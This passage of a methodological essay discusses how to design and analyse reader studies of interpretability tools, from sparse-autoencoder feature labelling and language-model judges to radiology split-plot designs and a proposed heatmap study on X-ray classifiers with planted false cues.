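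Researchers who want to compare autoencoders should therefore pay more attention to the correlation than to the match rate. GPT-5-mini gave the new autoencoders an average of 92.4% and the standard ones 92.1%. The 30 features came from both types at five settings, so each combination had about three, far too few to show whether people would see a difference this small.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are related. For example, a feature might activate on words about cats and promote words such as "cute". Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated the descriptions of 40 features for plausibility on a scale of 1 to 5, without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. A rating of 4 or more was a pass.

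| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, pass or fail | 37 of 40 | 0.826 |
| Two researchers, type of relation | 28 of 40 | 0.576 |
| Automatic score and first researcher, pass or fail | 38 of 40 | |
| Automatic score and second researcher, pass or fail | 37 of 40 | |

The type of relation was "equivalent" if the feature promoted the same concept that activated it, "shift" if it promoted a related concept, and "break" if it promoted an unrelated one. One of the paper's main findings is that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions at both ends are not equivalent. That finding depends on the relation labels, which a language model assigned and on which the two researchers agreed least.

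Liu and colleagues chose features with low, middle and high automatic scores. This makes agreement easier than in a random sample, because about 64% of all 250 features passed every test with a score of exactly 4, the threshold. When a second language model rescored the descriptions from the full set, it agreed with the first on only 80.4% of pass decisions.

In *Many Are My Names* (2026), two annotators instead judged whether amplifying a feature had a particular effect on the text a model wrote. They agreed on 93% of 191 texts (kappa 0.85), and a language model's labels matched the first annotator's on 92%. The annotators saw the language model's note on the effect before they answered, so they could check whether each text showed that effect, but not whether they would have described it the same way themselves.

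### Excerpts nested within features

In reader-study terms, each feature is a case. Excerpts are nested within features, so each excerpt provides information about only one feature. The three annotators in the *C²R* study made a total of 1,350 predictions on only 30 cases.

The difference matters if the conclusion is about features in general. Suppose one reader does *m* trials on each of *F* features. The variance of the reader's average accuracy is:

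variance = (variance between features) / *F* + (variance within features) / (*F* × *m*)

More trials on the same features shrink only the second term. The table assumes an average accuracy of 65% and a standard deviation of 25 points in true accuracy across features.

| Features | Trials per feature | Total trials | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 450 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 150 | 4,500 | 4.6 |
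| 150 | 3 | 450 | 2.8 |
| 450 | 1 | 450 | 2.2 |

Running ten times as many trials on the same 30 features barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 450 trials over 150 features nearly halves it. Treating the 450 trials on 30 features as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 4.9. Adding readers who judge the same features cannot reduce the variance below the floor described earlier.

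Many trials per feature are worthwhile if the aim is to decide which individual features are interpretable, but the number of features tested still limits what researchers can conclude about the rest of the autoencoder. Features can also overlap, as when an autoencoder splits "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry", so 30 features may provide less information than 30 unrelated cases.

### How the choice of features changes the finding

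Some features activate on a large share of inputs and others on very few. Jedryszek and Crook show how much this can affect a result. They tested whether stable features, which reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, are easier to interpret. They first compared the most and least stable features, matched for how often they activated, and found no difference in interpretability. The matching had left them with frequently active features, almost none of which were clearly interpretable, stable or not.

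Jedryszek and Crook then sampled less active features, from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activation frequency, and 141 of these were suitable for testing. A language model did the intruder task, and a feature passed if the model was right at least half the time. Nine of the 17 stable features passed (53%), compared with eight of the 124 others (6%). They warn that they chose this range knowing that stability seemed to matter there.

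A separate analysis of 12,204 features used no language model and counted a feature as interpretable if it matched a known biological annotation well enough. The table shows how many times more common interpretable features were among the stable features than among all the features.

| Activation frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Below 20th percentile | 1.88 |
| 20th to 60th | 1.97 |
| 60th to 80th | 1.08 |
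| Above 80th | 1.03 |
| All features | 1.47 |

How useful stability appears depends on which features a study samples. It is useless for frequently active features but nearly doubles the yield among rarer ones. The share of features counted as "interpretable" also depends on the pass mark. Of the 141 features, 17 (12%) passed at 50% accuracy, but 61 (43%) did significantly better than chance.

Investigators should say which population of features they mean, sample at random within bands of activation frequency, and report results for each band before combining them. How to weight the bands depends on the purpose. Someone describing the whole autoencoder should count every feature equally. An auditor who looks up the features active on a suspicious input will mostly see frequently active ones, so those should count for more.

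### The case for replacing readers with a language model

Most evaluations of features use language models as judges because there are too many features for people to judge. The autoencoders in the *C²R* study have 65,536 features each. If a person did ten intruder trials on each feature at 20 seconds a trial, one autoencoder would take about 3,600 hours. Jedryszek and Crook paid $28.76 for a language model to do 5,640 trials, and estimate that judging all 2,048 features in their autoencoder would cost about $420. A language model also has no memory of earlier trials, whereas a person may remember the feature from one trial to the next.

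Paulo and Belrose nevertheless treat human judgment as the gold standard and consider language models valid only as far as they correlate strongly with it. A small human check can support replacing human judges with a language model, but only within narrow limits. If two researchers and a language model agree on 37 of 40 features, the model will probably make similar decisions on the same question about similar features. The 95% interval for that agreement runs from about 80% to 97%, and it accounts for variation between features but not between researchers. The check is weak evidence about a different autoencoder, a harder question or a difference of half a point between two training methods. Agreement can also come from shared mistakes, which kappa does not detect.

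Overall agreement can hide errors that go mostly in one direction. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a language model judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists judged independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Language model accepted | 103 | 183 |
| Language model rejected | 35 | 402 |

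Measured against the psychologists' consensus, the language model had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 69%. It accepted more than twice as many features as the psychologists did, and they rejected 64% of those it accepted. In response, the researchers had a psychologist audit the language model's labels and sent uncertain cases to a panel of three. If the audit covered only features the language model had accepted, it would miss the 35 that the psychologists accepted but the language model rejected.

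A language model's score may also be misleading because of how the model reaches its answers. In Jedryszek and Crook's study, a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids scored 36.3% on the intruder task, slightly better than the language model's 34.3%. On 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the genuine stretches, the language model scored 15.3%, no better than guessing. The task mostly measured whether a feature activated on the same amino acid every time. A text study could prevent this by choosing intruders in which the highlighted word also appears in the genuine excerpts.

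The same study shows why researchers should test a language model on cases with known answers. On 20 features that simply detected an amino acid, the language model scored 17% when the researchers limited it to a very short answer and 97% when they gave it room to reason. Without these test cases, they could have concluded that the network was full of meaningless features when the fault was in their setup.

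Human annotations can sometimes replace both readers and language models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compare a feature's activations with labels that people have already attached to images, such as "striped belly" for a bird. They then change one attribute in an image and check whether the matching features respond. This method is repeatable and needs no new readers, but a feature gets no credit if its concept is not among the labels. The method also doesn't test whether a person looking at the feature would recognise the concept.

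### Testing whether the replacement is justified

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one person at a time and asks whether the language model or that person agrees better with the others. Let ρ_model be the share of examples on which the language model agrees at least as well as the person, and ρ_person the share on which the person agrees at least as well as the language model. The language model wins against that person if the data show that:

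ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

Here ε allows for the language model's lower cost. The language model passes if it wins against at least half of the people after a correction for multiple comparisons.

This version requires the same people to judge all the examples. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its test takes at least three human answers per example, replaces one with the language model's, and recalculates the agreement. By default, the language model passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if agreement among the people is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and must rise by less than 0.04, so agreement must stay above 0.56. About 100 examples are often enough for the test.

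Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%). With the best of several prompts for each, they passed in 95 (47.3%), though choosing the best prompt after seeing the results makes passing easier. Success depended mainly on the task, so passing on one task is poor evidence that a model will pass on another.

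The human checks in *From Input to Output* and *Many Are My Names* had only two people, too few for either test. In the *C²R* study, three people made 450 predictions each, but excerpts from the same feature are not independent, so resampling them one by one would understate the uncertainty. A test should instead resample whole features with all their excerpts, which leaves 30 cases. The psychologists' independent judgments of 723 features would be enough for a proper test, but the language model may well not pass because it gave many false positives.

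Both tests use people's shared opinion as the standard, which suits ratings. Intruder and prediction tasks have known answers, so investigators can also check whether people's answers and the language model's answers lead to the same conclusion about the conditions. Suppose people find 70% of intruders for one autoencoder and 60% for another, while a language model finds 85% and 84%. The language model is more accurate, but using it alone would hide a difference that matters to people. In Paulo and Belrose's study, people mostly found features clearer than the language model did. This reassured the researchers because it suggested that the model was not relying on patterns too convoluted for people. Researchers need to repeat that check with stronger models, which may detect patterns that people miss.

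### Tools that translate internal activity into text

Some newer tools go beyond labelling each feature and translate a network's internal activity into text. One example is the question-answering tool that Szablewski and colleagues tried on planted behaviour. No study appears to have tested such a tool with human readers.

A reader study of these tools would need a placebo. One group of readers could see a translation of the model's internal activity, and another could see a text of similar length and style written by a language model given only the prompt. Both groups would predict what the model does when the investigators change the prompt. If they did equally well, the translation would have given readers no useful information beyond what someone could infer from the prompt.

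## Sample size and a complete worked protocol

Before recruiting anyone, investigators need to decide how many readers and cases to use. They can calculate these numbers from the variance formula for the difference between two conditions if they have estimates of its terms. The best estimates come from a pilot study or an earlier study of the same kind.

### From a pilot study to a sample size

The investigators first choose the smallest difference worth detecting. They then pick a starting number of readers and cases, calculate the standard error the study would have, and increase either number until the study would have enough power. Power is the chance of finding a significant difference if the true difference is as large as the one they chose, and most investigators aim for at least 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, 80% power requires the chosen difference to be about 2.8 times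 the standard error, or slightly more if there are few readers.

Hillis and Schartz use Van Dyke's MRI study as a pilot and calculate how many cases a similar study would need to detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80% power.

| Readers | Cases | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total number of readings hardly changes, so investigators can use fewer readers or fewer cases, whichever are scarce. But with three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Using different readers for each condition requires more readings. Two groups of ten would need 135 cases and 2,700 readings.

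The number of cases needed also depends on whether the conclusion should extend to new cases. *Sample size estimation*, a textbook chapter, works through an example with ten readers and a difference of 0.044. The study needs 163 cases if readers and cases are both random, 133 if the readers are fixed and 53 if the cases are fixed. A study planned with 53 cases is therefore underpowered for conclusions about cases in general.

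Choosing the difference takes judgement. Hillis and Schartz recommend starting from the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *Sample size estimation* instead considers the difference observed in the pilot, or a "best case" of that difference plus two standard errors. For Van Dyke's data, these differences are 0.044 and about 0.088. A study planned around the best case would probably miss a true difference of 0.05, even if that difference mattered to patients.

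The pilot also has to resemble the planned study. Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis (2012), in *Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs*, reanalysed a study of a computer aid for finding breast cancer. The errors in a reader's AUC with and without the aid had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the two kinds of MRI in Van Dyke's study. A high correlation makes the estimated difference between conditions much more precise. If readers judge the same X-ray and label with and without a heatmap, the correlation may be closer to 0.95, and a study planned from Van Dyke's data would then use more cases than it needs.

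### Ten readers or 220

Van Dyke's estimates also show, in a hypothetical example, how two fully crossed designs with similar workloads can differ in precision. One design has 10 readers and 200 cases, and the other has 220 readers and 8 cases. The example starts with the variance components that Smith and Hillis report for 114 patients. For *K* cases, the error variance and the three covariances are multiplied by 114/*K*, while the variance in how readers respond to the conditions stays the same.

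For the first design, 114/200 is 0.57, so the variance of the difference is:

(2/10) × [0.000299 + 0.57 × (0.001079 − 0.000313 + 9 × 0.000118)] = 0.000268

The standard error is the square root of this, or 0.016. The table gives the results for both designs.

| Design | Total readings | Standard error, cases random | Standard error, cases fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 readers, 200 cases | 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
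| 220 readers, 8 cases | 3,520 | 0.059 | 0.009 |

The second design, which has more readers, looks better if the analysis treats the cases as fixed. If the conclusion should cover new cases, its standard error is more than three times that of the first design. With 80% power, the first design could then detect a difference as small as about 0.05, while the second could detect only differences of about 0.16 or more.

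The figure for eight cases is rough, because the error variance doesn't scale so simply in such a small sample. With Van Dyke's mix of patients, about three of the eight would have the disease, so each reader's AUC would depend on only 15 pairs of one diseased and one healthy case. The ChestAId experiment also had 220 readers and eight X-rays, but the figures here don't apply to it, because it measured accuracy instead of AUC and gave each physician only one kind of explanation.

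### Splitting readers and cases into blocks

In a split-plot design, investigators divide the readers and cases into blocks. Each reader judges every case in their own block under every condition, and no cases from other blocks. With *J* readers in *G* blocks, the (*J* − 1) in the variance formula becomes (*J*/*G* − 1), because only readers in the same block share cases. The part of the variance that adding readers can't reduce is therefore divided by the number of blocks.

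The next table applies this to Van Dyke's estimates. In each row, 20 readers judge 100 cases each under two conditions, for a total of 4,000 readings.

| Blocks | Readers per block | Cases needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully crossed) | 20 | 100 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 5 | 400 | 0.013 |

The readers do no extra work, but the investigators have to find and verify four times as many cases to reach the bottom row. *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) shows analytically that this trade-off holds in general. For the same number of readers and readings, the split-plot design is more precise but needs more cases with a known truth.

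Obuchowski and colleagues compare several designs that each total 720 readings. With six readers, relative efficiency is 0.83 when all of them judge the same 60 patients and 1.0 when they are split into two blocks, with 120 patients in total. Each reader does 120 readings in both designs. A design with four blocks reaches 1.33, but it also uses 12 readers, so the gain does not come from splitting alone.

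The comparison of digital and film mammography described earlier used split-plot designs with mammograms from real patients. It was part of VIPER, a set of five reader studies reported in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies* (Gallas, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Each study had 20 radiologists in four blocks. The studies differed in the share of women with cancer and in whether the mammograms of women without cancer were mostly clear or mostly suspicious.

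| Mammograms without cancer | Share with cancer | Total readings | AUC, digital minus film | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly clear | 10.6% | 6,911 | −0.029 | 0.024 |
| Mostly clear | 26.6% | 4,325 | −0.005 | 0.024 |
| Mostly clear | 45.6% | 2,390 | −0.025 | 0.025 |
| Mostly suspicious | 26.1% | 4,377 | −0.024 | 0.018 |
| Mostly suspicious | 45.2% | 2,379 | −0.047 | 0.023 |

Gallas and colleagues planned for standard errors below 0.03, and all five studies achieved them. That gave each study 86% power to detect the advantage of 0.11 that digital mammography had shown in the large trial, at a significance level of 1% to allow for five tests. They estimate that the five studies cost as much as two fully crossed ones would have.

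The first and third studies were almost equally precise, although the third used about a third as many readings. In the first, each radiologist saw an average of 18 women with cancer and 154 without; in the third, about 27 and 33. The first study had few cancers, and adding more healthy women did little to make up for that. Enriching the sample with cancers also changed the AUC by no more than 0.02. But radiologists did become more willing to recall patients. In the studies with mostly clear mammograms, sensitivity with digital images rose from 68% to 75% and specificity fell from 61% to 53%.

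Gallas compares the split-plot design that has the fewest cancers with a fully crossed design. The split-plot design has a standard error of 0.023 with 3,480 readings per format, and the crossed design has 0.041 with 8,700. Much of this advantage probably comes from the split-plot design's larger number of cancers, 80 compared with 30. The figure of 8,700 also seems too high, because 20 readers judging 30 cancers and 308 other cases would produce 6,760 readings. The split-plot design would still need only about half that many.

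Splitting can go too far. Gallas suggests at least three readers for each case, and at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases for each reader, so that investigators can estimate how well each reader performs.

Splitting should be easier in studies of planted flaws than in radiology, because an extra verified patient may require a biopsy or a year of follow-up, while an extra verified model requires some computing time and an automatic check. The extra models have to differ in more than their random starting points, though, because 100 near-copies of one model provide little more information than a single model.

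### A protocol for detecting false cues

The following protocol tests whether Grad-CAM heatmaps help people notice that a classifier relies on a false cue. The classifiers detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Nobody has run this study, and its sample size depends on planning assumptions that a pilot should check.

*Readers.* The readers are 24 engineers who test medical imaging models before release, because they would use the heatmaps in that work. They come from several companies and hospitals, so the result doesn't reflect one team's habits. If possible, the investigators choose them at random from a list of eligible people. The investigators also record each reader's experience and attitude to AI.

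*Cases.* Each case is a whole classifier, as in any study of bias. The main study uses 240 classifiers. Half are flawed, because an even split gives a precise AUC for the number of readings. The classifiers vary in architecture and training images, so they represent pneumothorax classifiers more broadly than copies of one network would. The reader sees each classifier's labels for 12 X-rays. Each of the four possible cues appears in two X-rays, and the other four X-rays contain no cue, so the choice of X-rays does not give away the flaw. The investigators draw the X-rays at random before anyone has seen a heatmap.

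*Planted truth.* The flawed classifiers rely on a hospital tag, a chest drain, a dark border or a slight blur, with 30 classifiers for each cue. Using several cues keeps the result from depending on one conspicuous flaw, and the protocol includes the blur because a heatmap may not show it clearly. The investigators verify each classifier as Adebayo and colleagues did, by adding the cues to other X-rays, and discard any that falls between their limits for flawed and normal models. Flawed and normal classifiers should be about equally accurate on ordinary X-rays, or readers could identify the flawed ones by counting mistakes.

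*Conditions.* Readers see the labels alone, the labels with real heatmaps, or the labels with placebo heatmaps. The main comparison is with the labels alone, because an engineer without heatmaps would still have the labels. The placebo shows whether any benefit comes from the information in the heatmaps. Each placebo is a heatmap that another classifier, chosen at random, produced for the same X-ray and label, so it looks realistic.

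*Order.* Each reader judges 40 classifiers under each condition and never sees the same classifier twice, because a reader who had found a flaw would remember it. The classifiers rotate through the conditions from one group of readers to the next. The readers and classifiers are split into two blocks, so four readers judge each classifier under each condition. Readers finish one condition before starting another, and see the classifiers in random order. Four readers follow each of the six possible orders of the conditions.

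All readers receive the same list of eight possible cues at the start, including four that no classifier uses, to limit what they carry over from one condition to the next. The investigators also compare the conditions using only the results from each reader's first condition, although this check is imprecise with eight readers per condition.

Investigators disagree about whether to tell readers how many positive cases to expect. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes not telling them as good practice, but the radiologists in VIPER were given a description of the mix. In this protocol, the investigators tell every reader that about half of the classifiers are flawed. Otherwise, readers would form their own estimates during the study, and might do so faster with heatmaps than without.

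*Rating scale.* Readers first decide whether they would report the classifier as relying on a false cue, then rate how strongly they suspect it. This follows VIPER, which used a separate 101-point scale for each of the two decisions. Because the rating can't contradict the decision, the sensitivity and specificity of the decisions give a point exactly on the ROC curve. Readers also name the cue they suspect.

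*Primary endpoint.* The primary endpoint is the difference in average empirical AUC between real heatmaps and labels alone. Using AUC prevents a change in readers' thresholds from distorting the result, and computing it empirically avoids distortion from a failed curve fit. In a secondary analysis, a reader's rating of a flawed classifier is set to the lowest possible value if the reader suspects the classifier but names the wrong cue.

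*Analysis.* The investigators treat readers and classifiers as random factors, because the conclusion should cover new engineers and new classifiers. U-statistics suit this design, since no reader judges every classifier, and FDA's free iMRMC software can carry out the analysis. The investigators compare real heatmaps with placebos only if the primary result is significant, so that running two tests doesn't raise the risk of a false positive.

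*Second-flaw test.* Afterwards, each reader takes the two-flaw test described earlier, on 40 new classifiers with heatmaps. The test checks whether discovering the chest-drain flaw makes readers miss the hospital tag. It needs 80 more classifiers in two blocks. It is secondary because it could reliably detect only an AUC drop of about 0.12 or more.

### Smallest effect and number of readers

The smallest effect worth detecting is an increase in AUC from 0.70 to 0.80. At 0.80, readers given one flawed and one sound classifier would be more suspicious of the flawed one eight times in ten, instead of seven. A smaller gain may not justify the time engineers spend studying heatmaps, though a team with very little time or very risky models could choose a different figure.

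Because readers never judge the same classifier twice, Cov1 drops out of the variance formula. With *m* readers judging each classifier under each condition, the same steps as before give:

variance of the difference = (2/*J*)[var(TR) + var(error) − Cov2 + *m*(Cov2 − Cov3)]

At an AUC of 0.70, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an error variance of about 0.0069 for a reader who judges 20 flawed and 20 sound classifiers. The correlations between readers come from Van Dyke's data, the closest available, and give a Cov2 of about 0.0020 and a Cov2 − Cov3 of about 0.00076. Assuming that 95% of readers' true gains fall within 0.10 of the average gain, var(TR) is about 0.0013. With 24 readers and *m* = 4, the standard error is 0.028.

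This gives more than 90% power to detect a gain of 0.10. The extra power guards against bad assumptions. If readers' gains varied twice as widely, power would still be just over 80%. A single block of 120 classifiers would take the readers as long but have a standard error of 0.032.

An observed difference of zero would also be informative, because the 95% interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.06 and rule out a gain of 0.10.

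The investigators should first run a pilot with six other readers and 30 other classifiers to measure how long each judgement takes, check whether the task is far too easy or too hard, and roughly estimate the variance terms. They should not use the pilot's difference between conditions to choose the effect size, because six readers are too few to estimate that difference well.

### What the study costs

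Radiologists can state the size of a study in readings. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, for example, had six readers judge 119 heart scans with and without a colour overlay, for 1,428 readings. Each reading in the false-cue study covers 12 X-rays, so it takes longer than reading a single X-ray would. The table assumes four minutes per classifier and an hour of training, including practice with feedback.

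| Part | Readings per reader | Total readings | Reader hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | | | 24 |
| Main study | 120 | 2,880 | 192 |
| Second-flaw test | 40 | 960 | 64 |
| Total | 160 | 3,840 | 280 |

Each reader works for 11 hours and 40 minutes, spread over several days. If each classifier took six minutes, the total would rise to 408 hours. The investigators also have to train and check 320 classifiers, and they should recruit a few spare readers in case some drop out.

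### A version for a small laboratory

A laboratory with less money could run the study with ten students, one false cue and two conditions. Each student judges 80 classifiers, 40 with labels alone and 40 with heatmaps, and half of each set are flawed. All the flawed classifiers rely on the hospital tag, so students decide whether each classifier relies on it.

| | Full study | Reduced study |
|---|---|---|
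| Readers | 24 engineers | 10 students |
| Classifiers | 320 | 80 |
| Conditions in the main study | 3 | 2 |
| Total readings | 3,840 | 800 |
| Reader hours, including training | 280 | 63 |
| Standard error of the main comparison | 0.028 | 0.045 |
| Smallest gain detectable with 80% power | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The laboratory gives up several conclusions in exchange. Without a placebo, it can't tell whether a benefit came from the information in the heatmaps or just from seeing a coloured patch. With only one cue, it learns nothing about cues that heatmaps show less clearly. The result applies to students like those in the study, and professional auditors might respond differently. The laboratory also can't tell whether heatmaps make readers miss a second flaw.

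The study would have only slightly better than even odds of detecting a true gain of 0.10. If the result is not significant, the laboratory should report the confidence interval and not conclude that the heatmaps don't work.

### Preregistration and reporting

Investigators preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. This prevents them from choosing afterwards among defensible analyses that give different answers, as different analyses of Van Dyke's data did. For the false-cue study, the plan would specify the primary endpoint, the smallest effect worth detecting, the order of the tests, and the rules for excluding readers and handling dropouts. The investigators should also deposit the list of flawed classifiers before the first reading, so that nobody can reclassify an inconvenient one later. If they change the sample size after the pilot, they should update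 the plan before the main study begins.

Published reader studies often leave out basic information. Dendumrongsup and colleagues found that 34 of the 51 studies they reviewed selected cases by criteria beyond the disease itself, for example to include difficult ones, but only 18 of those 34 explained how. Eleven of the 51 did not describe the readers' experience.

STARD-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2025, extends the STARD checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy to AI. It asks for details of the data, the AI system and its evaluation, and for attention to bias and fairness. A study of explanations needs the same information about the model, and more about the readers and the explanations. A report should include:

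- the purpose of the explanation and the people expected to use it
- the model's version, training data and accuracy, and the settings used to produce the explanations
- the source of the cases, how the investigators selected them, and the share of wrong outputs or flawed models
- the reference standard, who established it, and whether they had seen the model's output or explanation
- the readers' recruitment, experience, training and payment, and what the investigators told them about the model
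- the exact display in each condition, the order of the conditions, and any time between repeated readings
- the planned sample size, with the effect size and variance estimates behind it
- the number of readers who dropped out and the number the investigators excluded, for each condition
- sensitivity and specificity, or accuracy with right and wrong advice, as well as the primary result and its confidence interval
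- whether readers, cases and models were random or fixed, and which populations the conclusion covers
- the estimated variance components, which other investigators need to plan their own studies
- any departure from the preregistered plan

Investigators should also share their analysis code and each reader's de-identified answer to each case. VIPER's investigators did this in *viperData*, a public package that contains the study's data and the functions for analysing them. If an explanation study released similar data, other researchers could test whether its result holds when they treat the cases as random. They could also use the data to plan new studies, instead of relying on estimates from MRI scans of the aorta.
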